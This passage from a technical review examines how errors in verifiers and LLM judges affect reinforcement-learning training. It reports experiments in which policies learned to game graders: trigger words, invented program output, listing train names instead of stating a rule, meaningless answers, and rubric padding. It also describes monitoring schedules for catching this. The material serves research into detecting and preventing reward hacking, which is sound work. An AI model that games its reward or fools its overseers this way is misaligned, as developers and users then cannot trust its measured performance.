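| Wrong attempts rewarded | 0.35 | 2.45 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Share of rewards going to right attempts | 65% | 28% | 99% | 95% |
| Chance that all eight verdicts are the same | 24% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 24% |
| Gap in advantage between right and wrong | 1.70 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.70 |

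On the hard task, the model learns more per group from the strict grader, even though it learns nothing from the quarter of groups in which all eight verdicts are identical. When the strict grader accepts only the right attempt, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. The lenient grader usually accepts two or three wrong attempts as well, and when it accepts three attempts in total, each gets an advantage of only +1.29.

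On the easy task the graders' ranking reverses, because the useful information is which attempt is wrong. The lenient grader rejects few attempts, and most of those are wrong. The strict grader rejects 2.45 right attempts for every 0.95 wrong ones. Without the division by the standard deviation, which the Dr. GRPO variant omits, the average gap would be 0.6 in all four columns.

Rad and colleagues' policy initially solved about one problem in eight, so their test resembles the left half of the table. Their result is good evidence that random false positives do more harm on hard tasks, but it doesn't show that they do more harm in general.

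### Whether more training makes up for the noise

In Rad and colleagues' model, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. Training with a grader whose J is 0.5 would take roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. Their runs were too short to confirm this.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on school mathematics, with two small Qwen2.5 models and planted errors of both kinds. Increasing the number of attempts per problem did not close the accuracy gap, even with much more computation. In theory, the KL penalty, which many developers add to discourage the model from moving away from its original version, also prevents full recovery. Rad and colleagues show that training with this penalty settles between the original model and a perfect one, and that a lower J leaves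 the model closer to the original.

Models also differ in how much random noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on a random share of questions. With 40% reversed, which gives a J of 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

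The Qwen result may overstate how much grader noise training can tolerate. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained on entirely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points on correct rewards. J is zero for random rewards, so the policy should have learned nothing. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems. Whatever the cause, noise tolerance measured with these models and this benchmark is weak evidence about noise tolerance with other models and tasks.

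### Whether to aim for precision or for J

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks and reversed every verdict in a random share of the groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average validation reward late in training stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free run, and with 30% it was about two points lower. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the confidence intervals include larger losses.

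Gupta and Joshi describe a disagreement over practice, in which Plesner and colleagues advise developers to put precision first and Rad and colleagues advise them to maximize J. The current version of Plesner and colleagues' paper no longer gives that advice, and it explains why their test of unequal error rates couldn't have supported it. In each group, one random draw decided whether to reject all the right attempts, and another decided whether to accept all the wrong ones. If neither happens, the advantages are correct. If both happen, they are exactly reversed, and if only one happens, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. With rates of 5% and 35%, these outcomes have probabilities of 62%, 2% and 36%. The average signal is again J times the correct one, and swapping the two rates changes nothing apart from the effect of a small penalty for badly formatted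 answers.

They also trained policies on the verdicts of two language-model judges. The validation reward peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with real unit tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges had a recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. This suggests that precision matters in training, but the low precision could be partly a result of the failed training. Precision also falls when a policy gets worse, and each judge graded only the policy it had trained, in a single run.

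For random errors, J is a better guide than precision. Suppose a strict grader accepts 20% of right attempts and no wrong ones, while a lenient grader accepts 90% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones. On a task where one attempt in eight is right, the strict grader's precision is 100% and the lenient grader's is 39%. But the strict grader rejects all eight attempts in 80% of groups, and the lenient grader produces nearly three times the average gap in advantage between right and wrong attempts. Precision is the better guide only if the false positives are of a kind that the policy can learn to produce.

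### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

On the hard task above, the lenient grader rewards more than twice as many wrong attempts as right ones. The policy still improves on average because any one kind of wrong attempt earns a reward only 35% of the time. It would not improve if the grader always accepted one kind of wrong attempt.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error *systematic* if it depends on some property of the task or the output, such as a format or a phrase. They added such errors to a perfect checker for sums of long decimal numbers, then used the faulty checker's reward to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four attempts per problem and new problems at every step. They also recorded a *reference reward*, the score that the perfect checker gave the same outputs, but did not train on it. The table shows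 accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
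| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |

False negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected a format, the model stopped using it and then learned almost normally. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every right answer in English, so the false-negative rate began close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector, after which both improved at arithmetic.

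The delay was not always small. After 500 steps, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of its right answers at random, and 6.1 points behind when the checker accepted half of its wrong ones, although J is 0.5 in both cases. Rejecting right answers slowed OLMo more, which is the opposite of Rad and colleagues' result. But it fits the right half of the eight-attempt table, since OLMo can learn to solve more than nine in ten of these problems.

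False positives did lasting damage when the policy could learn what triggered them. Under the 10% tolerance, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every attempt then earned a reward, so the advantages shrank toward zero and learning plateaued. The trigger word "Certainly" had a similar effect, because the policy put it in front of otherwise sensible working. When the trigger was "python", the policy learned to write what looked like a program, followed by an invented result. Rewarding this displaced the correct working, and accuracy collapsed. The pattern was the same across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

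### Why the initial error rates did not predict the outcome

Egashira and colleagues trained 51 more policies to find out what separates a plateau from a collapse. Each policy's checker accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. For each phrase, they calculated a *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage, under the perfect checker, of outputs generated before training that contained the phrase. A positive value means that the phrase tends to appear in right answers. The table shows four of the phrases.

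| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common, so the two checkers had roughly similar false-positive rates at the start. The policy learned to use "to the result" while still doing the sum, and its accuracy plateaued. It learned to repeat the prompt over and over to produce "reason step by", and it stopped answering. "Let me verify" was also a bad sign, but it was rare enough that correct answers replaced it before the policy came to rely on it.

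A grader with a lower error rate could do more harm. When Egashira and colleagues allowed tolerance on only one side of the right answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers than before, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided margin rewards consistently overestimating or underestimating. *scBench* allows one-sided margins.

The outcome also depended on which model was trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so that fault had no effect on it. But the tolerance that led the other two models to plateau made this one collapse at every setting except the tightest, 0.01%. Its answers were already close to right, and rewarding near misses gave it little training signal for improvement.

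Making a trigger earn false rewards less often can be enough to make it harmless. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy didn't exploit it. Measuring the false-positive rate for each suspected trigger is therefore more useful than measuring one overall rate.

In a hybrid grader that requires both parts to accept, a trigger that fools one part earns no reward unless the output also satisfies the other. If a phrase reliably made the tram judge accept a method as suitable, the policy would still need an estimate within the script's tolerance. But it could learn to reach that estimate by the easiest method, suitable or not. This is a prediction, because Egashira and colleagues tested only single checkers, on arithmetic.

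### A checker that a policy exploited

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a fault in a checker that nobody planted. The task is to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker, an ordinary program, applies the proposed rule to the trains in the problem and compares the results with the known directions. It therefore also accepts a list that names each eastbound train, even though the list contains no rule.

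A stricter checker runs the same answer on a copy of the problem in which the trains and cars have new names. A real rule still works on the copy, but a list of the old names fails. This is a metamorphic test, like the tests with rewritten answers described earlier, but it changes the problem instead of the answer.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the stricter checker. For the first copy, the original checker's reward and the stricter checker's score rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the stricter score leveled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The copy trained with the stricter checker showed almost no gap. An audit of outputs from before training, or from the first 200 steps, would have found little wrong with the original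 checker.

The same shortcut appears in released models. GPT-5 nano used it on 184 of the 250 problems in the hardest tier, while GPT-4o never used it. GPT-5 mini used it more often at higher reasoning effort, going from none of 1,000 problems at the lowest setting to more than 80 at the highest. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so the controlled experiment is better evidence that the checker caused the behavior, though it covers only one model and one kind of puzzle.

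Models can also exploit judges, including judges that grade with rubrics, but this case shows that replacing a judge with a deterministic program doesn't remove the risk.

### Leaky tests that did little damage

Some systematic false positives do far less harm. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks with GRPO in ten runs of 400 steps each. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used the much larger MBPP+ set. As described earlier, about half of the rewarded programs that failed MBPP+ were actually incorrect.

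The policy trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward than the policy trained on the larger set of tests, but scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 held-out tasks (90% interval: 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower). Among its rewarded programs, the share that failed the larger set rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Two other small models, trained for 800 steps, showed no rise in this share, although the experiment could have missed a moderate rise in one of them.

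The wrong programs seem to have been mistakes the models already made before training, since Zhang found the same wrong outputs in samples from the untrained models. On the task where false positives persisted longest, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search found no sign of deliberate tricks.

The most likely reason for the contrast with Egashira and colleagues' results is that the triggers differ in how widely they work. "Certainly" earned a reward on every problem, so each reward strengthened the same habit. A gap in the tests for one MBPP task helps only with that task, so the policy learns little that it can reuse from a program that slips through. Similarly, if the tram grader's tolerance happens to admit one flawed analysis of one city's data, that is a minor fault. A judge that accepts any method described as "widely used" is a more serious one, because the policy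 can repeat that phrase in every report.

Zhang's result also has limits. Training raised held-out accuracy by only 1.6 to 2.9 points with either set of tests, so a loss near the top of the interval would be a sizable share of that gain. Small models may also be less able to find and repeat a shortcut. Even if the leaks didn't harm the policy, developers watching only the training reward would have overestimated the improvement.

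### What false negatives cost

On hard tasks, random false negatives do less damage than random false positives at the same J, but they still remove some of the training signal. If only one attempt in eight is right and the grader rejects it without accepting any of the others, the policy learns nothing from that group. False negatives may also be more common on hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge working without reference answers rejected 49% of right responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. An average false-negative rate would hide this difference, and the policy would lose the most signal on the problems it most needs to learn.

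Correcting false negatives can therefore improve a policy. *TinyV* used a small model to recheck the answers its checker had rejected, and Gupta and Joshi report that the average score rose from 51.8 to 54.5. Plesner and colleagues see no conflict with their own results, because the tasks and the kinds of error were different.

Systematic false negatives can also be so broad that the grader rejects everything in one subject. Training then can't improve the policy there, as Egashira and colleagues point out. A narrower bias could teach the policy to avoid whatever the grader wrongly rejects, which does no harm if it is only a format in arithmetic. But if the tram judge always rejected a sound, unfamiliar statistical method, the policy would probably learn to avoid that method even for data that call for it. Its acceptance rate would recover and the measured false-negative rate would fall,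 but its reports would be worse.

### Correcting rewards with measured error rates

If evaluators know a grader's error rates, they can try to undo the errors during training. Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do this. Their *backward* correction replaces each reward with one that is right on average. For a yes-or-no grader, this amounts to the Rogan-Gladen formula applied to a single verdict:

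corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) / J

With a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 35%, an accepted output gets a corrected reward of 0.95 / 0.6 = 1.58 and a rejected one gets −0.05 / 0.6 = −0.08. The grader accepts a right output 65% of the time, so a right output's expected reward is 0.65 × 1.58 − 0.35 × 0.08, or 1. A wrong output's is 0. When J (0.6 here) is small, the corrected rewards become very large in both directions, which adds noise to the training.

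Feeding these corrected rewards into GRPO would have no effect, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation cancels the correction exactly. As Gupta and Joshi note, developers have to apply the correction after that step. Egashira and colleagues describe the result as effectively a change in the learning rate, which helps explain why it can offset random errors.

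The *forward* correction needs only the false-negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues estimate this rate during training by sending about a tenth of the checker's rejections to a small language model. Suppose the tram script accepts 400 reports and rejects 600, and the small model rechecks 60 of the rejections and marks six as correct. That implies the script wrongly rejected about 60 reports in all. If the 400 accepted reports are all correct, the false-negative rate is about 60 / 460, or 13%.

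The small model's errors affect the estimate. If that model also accepted three of the 54 wrong reports in its sample, the count would rise from six to nine and the estimated rate to 18%. Evaluators who use this method therefore need expert labels on some of the rechecked rejections.

In a test with planted false negatives that depended on format, the corrected policy scored 31.2 and the uncorrected one 20.4. With real verifiers, the gains over the rule-based reward were smaller, between 1.2 and 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* takes a similar approach and, for some reward models, estimates the flip rates from labeled examples. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

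These corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is right. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on training data whose reference answers included a model's own mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, it failed even with the true error rates. In such data, the checker gets the same questions wrong every time, and an average error rate doesn't show which ones.

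Nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can exploit, and there is little reason to expect them to work. Both treat all accepted outputs alike, so an invented result that contains "python" would get the same reward as a correct sum. A false-positive rate measured before training would also soon be out of date, because the rate could approach 100% within 50 steps in Egashira and colleagues' runs.

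Stopping this kind of exploitation requires trusted verdicts on individual outputs. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker for one step in every ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. They had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse, and even then the policy usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct working. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes a correction that uses correctness labels from an audit of some of the policy's responses. It reduced exploitation and increased correctness in contextual bandits, but these are simplified decision problems, very different from professional reports.

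### Choosing the best of many samples

Developers can also use a grader without training a model on it, by generating many outputs and keeping one that the grader accepts. The chance that this output is right equals the grader's precision. On the hard task, where one attempt in eight is right, precision is 65% for the strict grader and 28% for the lenient one, even though both have the same J. Generating more outputs makes the grader more likely to accept at least one, but it doesn't raise the precision.

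A judge that gives a score lets developers be more selective, because they can keep only the highest-scoring output. With many samples, this has the same effect as setting a very high pass mark. *ROC-n-reroll*, by Dorner and colleagues, analyzes this case with the ROC curve, which plots the judge's recall against its false-positive rate as the pass mark changes. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the result, the accuracy developers can reach depends on the part of the curve where the false-positive rate is almost zero, and tests with few samples can't predict that accuracy.

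Suppose two judges score tram reports from a policy that is right one time in eight. Their results are identical at the ordinary pass mark but differ at a much higher one.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Reports generated per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either judge, ordinary pass mark | 80% | 20% | 36% | 4 |
| First judge, high pass mark | 10% | 0.1% | 93% | 75 |
| Second judge, high pass mark | 10% | 2% | 42% | 33 |

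A trial with four reports per task would show no difference between the judges, while one with 75 would strongly favor the first. Expert labels could reveal the difference in advance, but only in large numbers. By the rule of three, showing that a false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong reports with no false positives among them.

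## How error rates change as the policy learns

A grader's error rates depend on the mix of outputs it grades, and training changes that mix. If a judge nearly always accepts one rare kind of wrong output, its false-positive rate can start low and climb steeply as the policy produces that kind more often, even though the judge has not changed.

Suppose the tram judge accepts 95% of the unsuitable methods that the report calls "widely used" and 10% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is the average of those two figures, weighted by how often the phrase appears. The table assumes a constant recall of 95%.

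| Stage of training | Unsuitable methods called "widely used" | Judge's false-positive rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 11% | 0.84 |
| Middle | 30% | 36% | 0.60 |
| End | 90% | 87% | 0.09 |

An expert who labeled 100 unsuitable methods at the start would see the phrase about once, too rarely to notice a pattern. The two rates, 10% and 95%, stay the same throughout, so separate error rates for each kind of output stay accurate longer than an overall rate. The change can also be fast, as it was in Egashira and colleagues' runs.

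### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

Error rates can also shift when the policy improves without finding a trigger. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, without reference answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, was 32% for solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Judges also accepted a slightly larger share of correct answers when stronger models wrote them.

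Weak models often contradict themselves, which gives a judge an easy reason to reject their solutions. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so its solution looks sound.

Precision can hide this change. Suppose the judge has a recall of 95% for both models, and the weaker model answers correctly 50% of the time while the stronger one does so 90% of the time. Precision rises from 75% to 91% because the stronger model produces fewer wrong answers, but J falls from 0.63 to 0.12. An evaluator who tracked only precision would conclude that the grader had improved, even though it had lost most of its ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

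False negatives may increase too, as the policy starts to solve harder problems, on which judges reject more correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found that 39% of the false negatives on hard problems occurred because the judge tried to solve the problem itself and made a mistake.

These comparisons are between different models, though, not stages of one model's training. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat the same shift as only a hypothesis for graders that have a reference answer. The result is more relevant to the tram grader's judge, which has no reference for a suitable method, than to its script.

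### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked a judge's errors as the policy trained. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubric rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions in each subject. The training judge and the panel of three stronger models then graded the answers with the same rubrics.

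Their measure, the *exploitation rate*, covers only criteria that the training judge has newly credited, meaning that it marks them as met now but did not 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. Criteria on which the panel disagrees don't count as rejected.

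| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

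On the untrained policy's medical answers, the weak judge's false positives made up 10.3% of all criteria, compared with 4.8% for the strong judge. These measurements showed which judge was worse, but not that its errors would increase during training.

The exploitation rate is closer to one minus precision, calculated only on newly credited criteria, than to a false-positive rate. It can be high even when the policy has learned nothing. Suppose a policy meets the same 30 of 100 criteria at both checkpoints. A judge with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 5%, whose errors are independent between checkpoints, will newly credit about 6.3 unmet criteria and 1.4 met ones by chance. The exploitation rate is then 82%, even though the policy isn't exploiting the judge.

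For the same reason, the rate can rise just because real improvement has slowed. Slower improvement can't fully explain the rise for the weak judge, because its reward kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off, so the total undeserved credit was growing. A separate test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations graded by GPT-4.1 supports this. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

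The figures for the strong judge are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 labels per subject. The strong judge and the panel members had a macro-F1 of about 0.80 in both subjects, while the weak judge scored 0.76 and 0.75. So when the panel rejects something the strong judge credited, the panel may be wrong. The experts also labeled older models' answers using other rubrics, so their labels don't show how accurate the panel is on a trained policy's answers.

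The kinds of error stayed much the same throughout training. In 36% of the wrong credits, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the exact claim. Models sorted the errors, so these shares are approximate. But their stability suggests that expert labels from the start of training can show which errors to watch for, though not how common those errors will become.

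### Judge error and rubric error

A stable exploitation rate doesn't guarantee that outputs are improving, because the rubric may omit something important. To separate judging errors from gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the training judge and the panel apply the same rubric to the same answers, so that any disagreement came from how they judged. They also had the panel's models compare answers with and without the rubric, where any difference in the verdicts points to the rubric.

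In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel's models chose the trained policy's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

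The rubrics probably explain the loss in overall quality. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Answers nearly tripled in length during training. The loss was more than twice as large with the weak judge as with the better one, but even the better judge couldn't apply criteria that the rubrics didn't contain. Another rubric-based test might not reveal the problem, since the HealthBench score rose in the same run.

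The size of the effect is uncertain. In the comparison without a rubric, the prompt instructed the models to rank a short, accurate answer above one that lists many items and gets several wrong, which probably favored the original model. On HealthBench's questions, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. No experts compared the answers, so the result is good evidence that a rubric score and overall quality can diverge, but weaker evidence of how much they did.

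For tram reports, experts would compare a report from early in training with a later one on the same data, without seeing the rubric or knowing which came first. If the later reports meet more criteria by the experts' own labels but the experts prefer the early ones, the rubric needs revising.

### One faulty part in a hybrid grader

*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid grader whose judge was much less accurate than anyone had realized. The model in training played a customer of a flight-booking assistant and earned a reward when the assistant broke one of 20 rules. Programs checked 16 of the rules, and a judge helped score the other four: mentioning upgrades, suggesting a return flight, asking for confirmation before changing a booking, and keeping internal pricing private. A false positive here is a reported violation that didn't happen.

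Two of the researchers independently labeled 208 cases from the four judged rules. They disagreed on one, for a kappa of 0.985, so the rules were clear. The table compares the judge's labels with theirs on the remaining 207.

| | Humans: violation | Humans: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: violation** | 38 | 121 |
| **Judge: no violation** | 4 | 44 |

The judge agreed with the humans on 39.6% of cases, for a kappa of 0.084. Its false-positive rate was 73% and its false-negative rate 10%, which gives a J of 0.17. It made the same mistakes each time, which is why an earlier check of its consistency had looked reassuring. When it graded 50 conversations repeatedly, it gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time.

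The errors also varied by rule. The share of reported violations that were real was 65% for the upgrade rule, 18% for the pricing rule, 12% for the return-flight rule and zero for the confirmation rule. In the run that used GRPO, the judge's reports of confirmation-rule violations rose from 133 to 302 during training. A program that looked for booking changes made without prior confirmation found none in those cases. The assistant hardly ever changed a booking, so it had few chances to break the rule.

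These are counts, so they don't give the judge's false-positive rate at either point. The program could also miss a violation that depends on wording. But the human labels and the program's results both indicate that the judge's reports on this rule were wrong. A second run, with a different training method, showed no such rise, so a faulty judge doesn't always lead to exploitation.

The problem barely affected the grader's summary figure, which counts the different rules broken at least once. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the judge with programs for all four rules, the best models' count fell from 12 to 11. Separate figures for each judged rule would have shown the fault at once, and a program could have checked the confirmation rule instead of the judge from the beginning.

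### Better accuracy before training, worse results after it

Static accuracy doesn't reliably predict which grader will train the best policy. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Hugging Face answer checker alone, and with hybrid graders in which a language model rechecked the answers the checker rejected. They didn't train a policy on a language model's verdicts alone.

The table's precision and recall figures are averages over four mathematics datasets. They describe each model's verdicts on answers that the checker had not accepted, measured before any policy trained on them. The last three columns show the best score from each run. Runs on the first two training sets were scored on six mathematics tests, and runs on the third were scored on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

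| Model that rechecks rejections | Precision | Recall | DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | WebInstruct (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | – | – |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

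Fine-tuning made the DeepSeek model more accurate on both measures but a worse source of rewards. With its rewards, the policy did worse on two of the three training sets than with the checker alone, and in general science it ended up slightly below the untrained policy's 36.4. The most accurate model, general-verifier, did well on all three sets, so accuracy was relevant, although it didn't show the fine-tuned model's weakness.

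To find that weakness, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers. The training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score until about step 450 on DeepScaleR, step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 in general science, then rose above it. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or long meaningless text, which the fine-tuned model accepted. On DeepScaleR, GPT-4o's score later fell steeply. The table's 55.6 comes from the best checkpoint, so it understates the damage at the last one.

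The rule for combining verdicts contributed to this failure because it let the second model overrule the checker, which had rejected the meaningless answers. If the rule had required both to accept, a single-symbol answer would have received no reward, but correct answers in unusual formats would also have failed.

Testing the graders with deliberately bad answers only partly predicted which ones the policy would exploit. The fine-tuned model accepted 30% of answers that consisted of empty symbols, and the same model before fine-tuning accepted 24%, yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the other version's faults. A third model, xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of each main kind of bad answer. When they trained with it, the reward stayed within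 0.004 of GPT-4o's score. A high acceptance rate on such tests is therefore a reason to expect exploitation, but it doesn't prove that exploitation will occur in a given run. Even a hybrid grader that has done well on labeled runs, as *Gaia2*'s did, needs new labels once a policy has trained against it.

### The trusted judge can be wrong too

The panel and GPT-4o are language models, so a policy may learn to mislead them even without training on their verdicts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used as the gold standard. The judges' agreement with that standard before training didn't indicate how well they would work in training.

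A gap between the training reward and a trusted model's score is strong evidence of a problem, but agreement between them is weak evidence that there isn't one. So experts have to read some of the final outputs even when the two scores agree.

### A measurement schedule

Evaluators could collect expert labels for the tram grader at three stages, using the same tasks each time so that they don't mistake a change in the tasks for a change in the grader.

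| Stage | Reports that experts label | What the labels measure |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A random sample from each of the four pairs of script and judge verdicts, written by the untrained policy | Initial error rates of the script, the judge and the combined verdict |
| Middle | A new sample of the same kind, plus extra reports that the grader newly accepts | Changes in those rates, and the share of new acceptances that are wrong |
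| End | The same kind of sample from the final policy, on the original tasks and on new ones, plus pairs of early and late reports | Final error rates, and whether the rubric omits something important |

At every stage, experts should give the same kinds of separate labels as before, without knowing which stage a report comes from. Mixing some of the early reports into later batches would show whether the experts' own standards have shifted. When calculating overall error rates, evaluators have to either exclude the extra reports from the middle stage or reweight them.

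Developers who change the grader during training should run the old and new versions on the same saved reports. Otherwise, nobody can tell how much of a change in the error rates came from the policy.

Evaluators need few labels to detect severe exploitation. If the reports are independent, about 32 wrong reports at each stage give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 10% to 40%, while a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200. If the final policy is right 80% of the time, evaluators would have to label about 1,000 randomly chosen reports to find 200 wrong ones.

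Exploitation began within 50 steps in some of the experiments and after 450 in others, so scheduling the middle stage at a fixed point in training could miss it. A trusted model can grade a few hundred reports at every checkpoint, and evaluators can bring in the experts early if the trusted model's score stops tracking the training reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that doesn't need a second grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks. In all four main runs, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The gap can help decide when to stop training, but it doesn't measure any error rate and can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

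For each stage, evaluators should publish the count for each combination of verdict pair and expert label, and each criterion's false-positive and false-negative rates with intervals. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also recommend reporting a trusted reward beside the training reward, results for both the best and the final checkpoint, tests with adversarial outputs, and the share of outputs for which the grader returns no valid verdict. Evaluators should also report the grader's version and settings.

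Researchers have tried only some of this schedule in training:

| Part of the schedule | Status |
|---|---|
| A trusted grader scores outputs throughout training | Tested by Huang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues with language models, and by Egashira and colleagues and Helff and colleagues with stricter programs |
| Share of new credits that are wrong | Tested by Mahmoud and colleagues with a panel of models, not experts |
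| Comparison with and without the rubric | Tested by Mahmoud and colleagues with models, not experts |
| Human labels for each judged rule | Tested by Mishra and colleagues on one set of evaluation conversations, not at several stages |
| Both error rates at the start and end of training | Recommended by Gupta and Joshi |
| Expert labels at three stages, sampled by pair of verdicts and split by component | Recommended here by extension from the sampling methods above, but untested in training |
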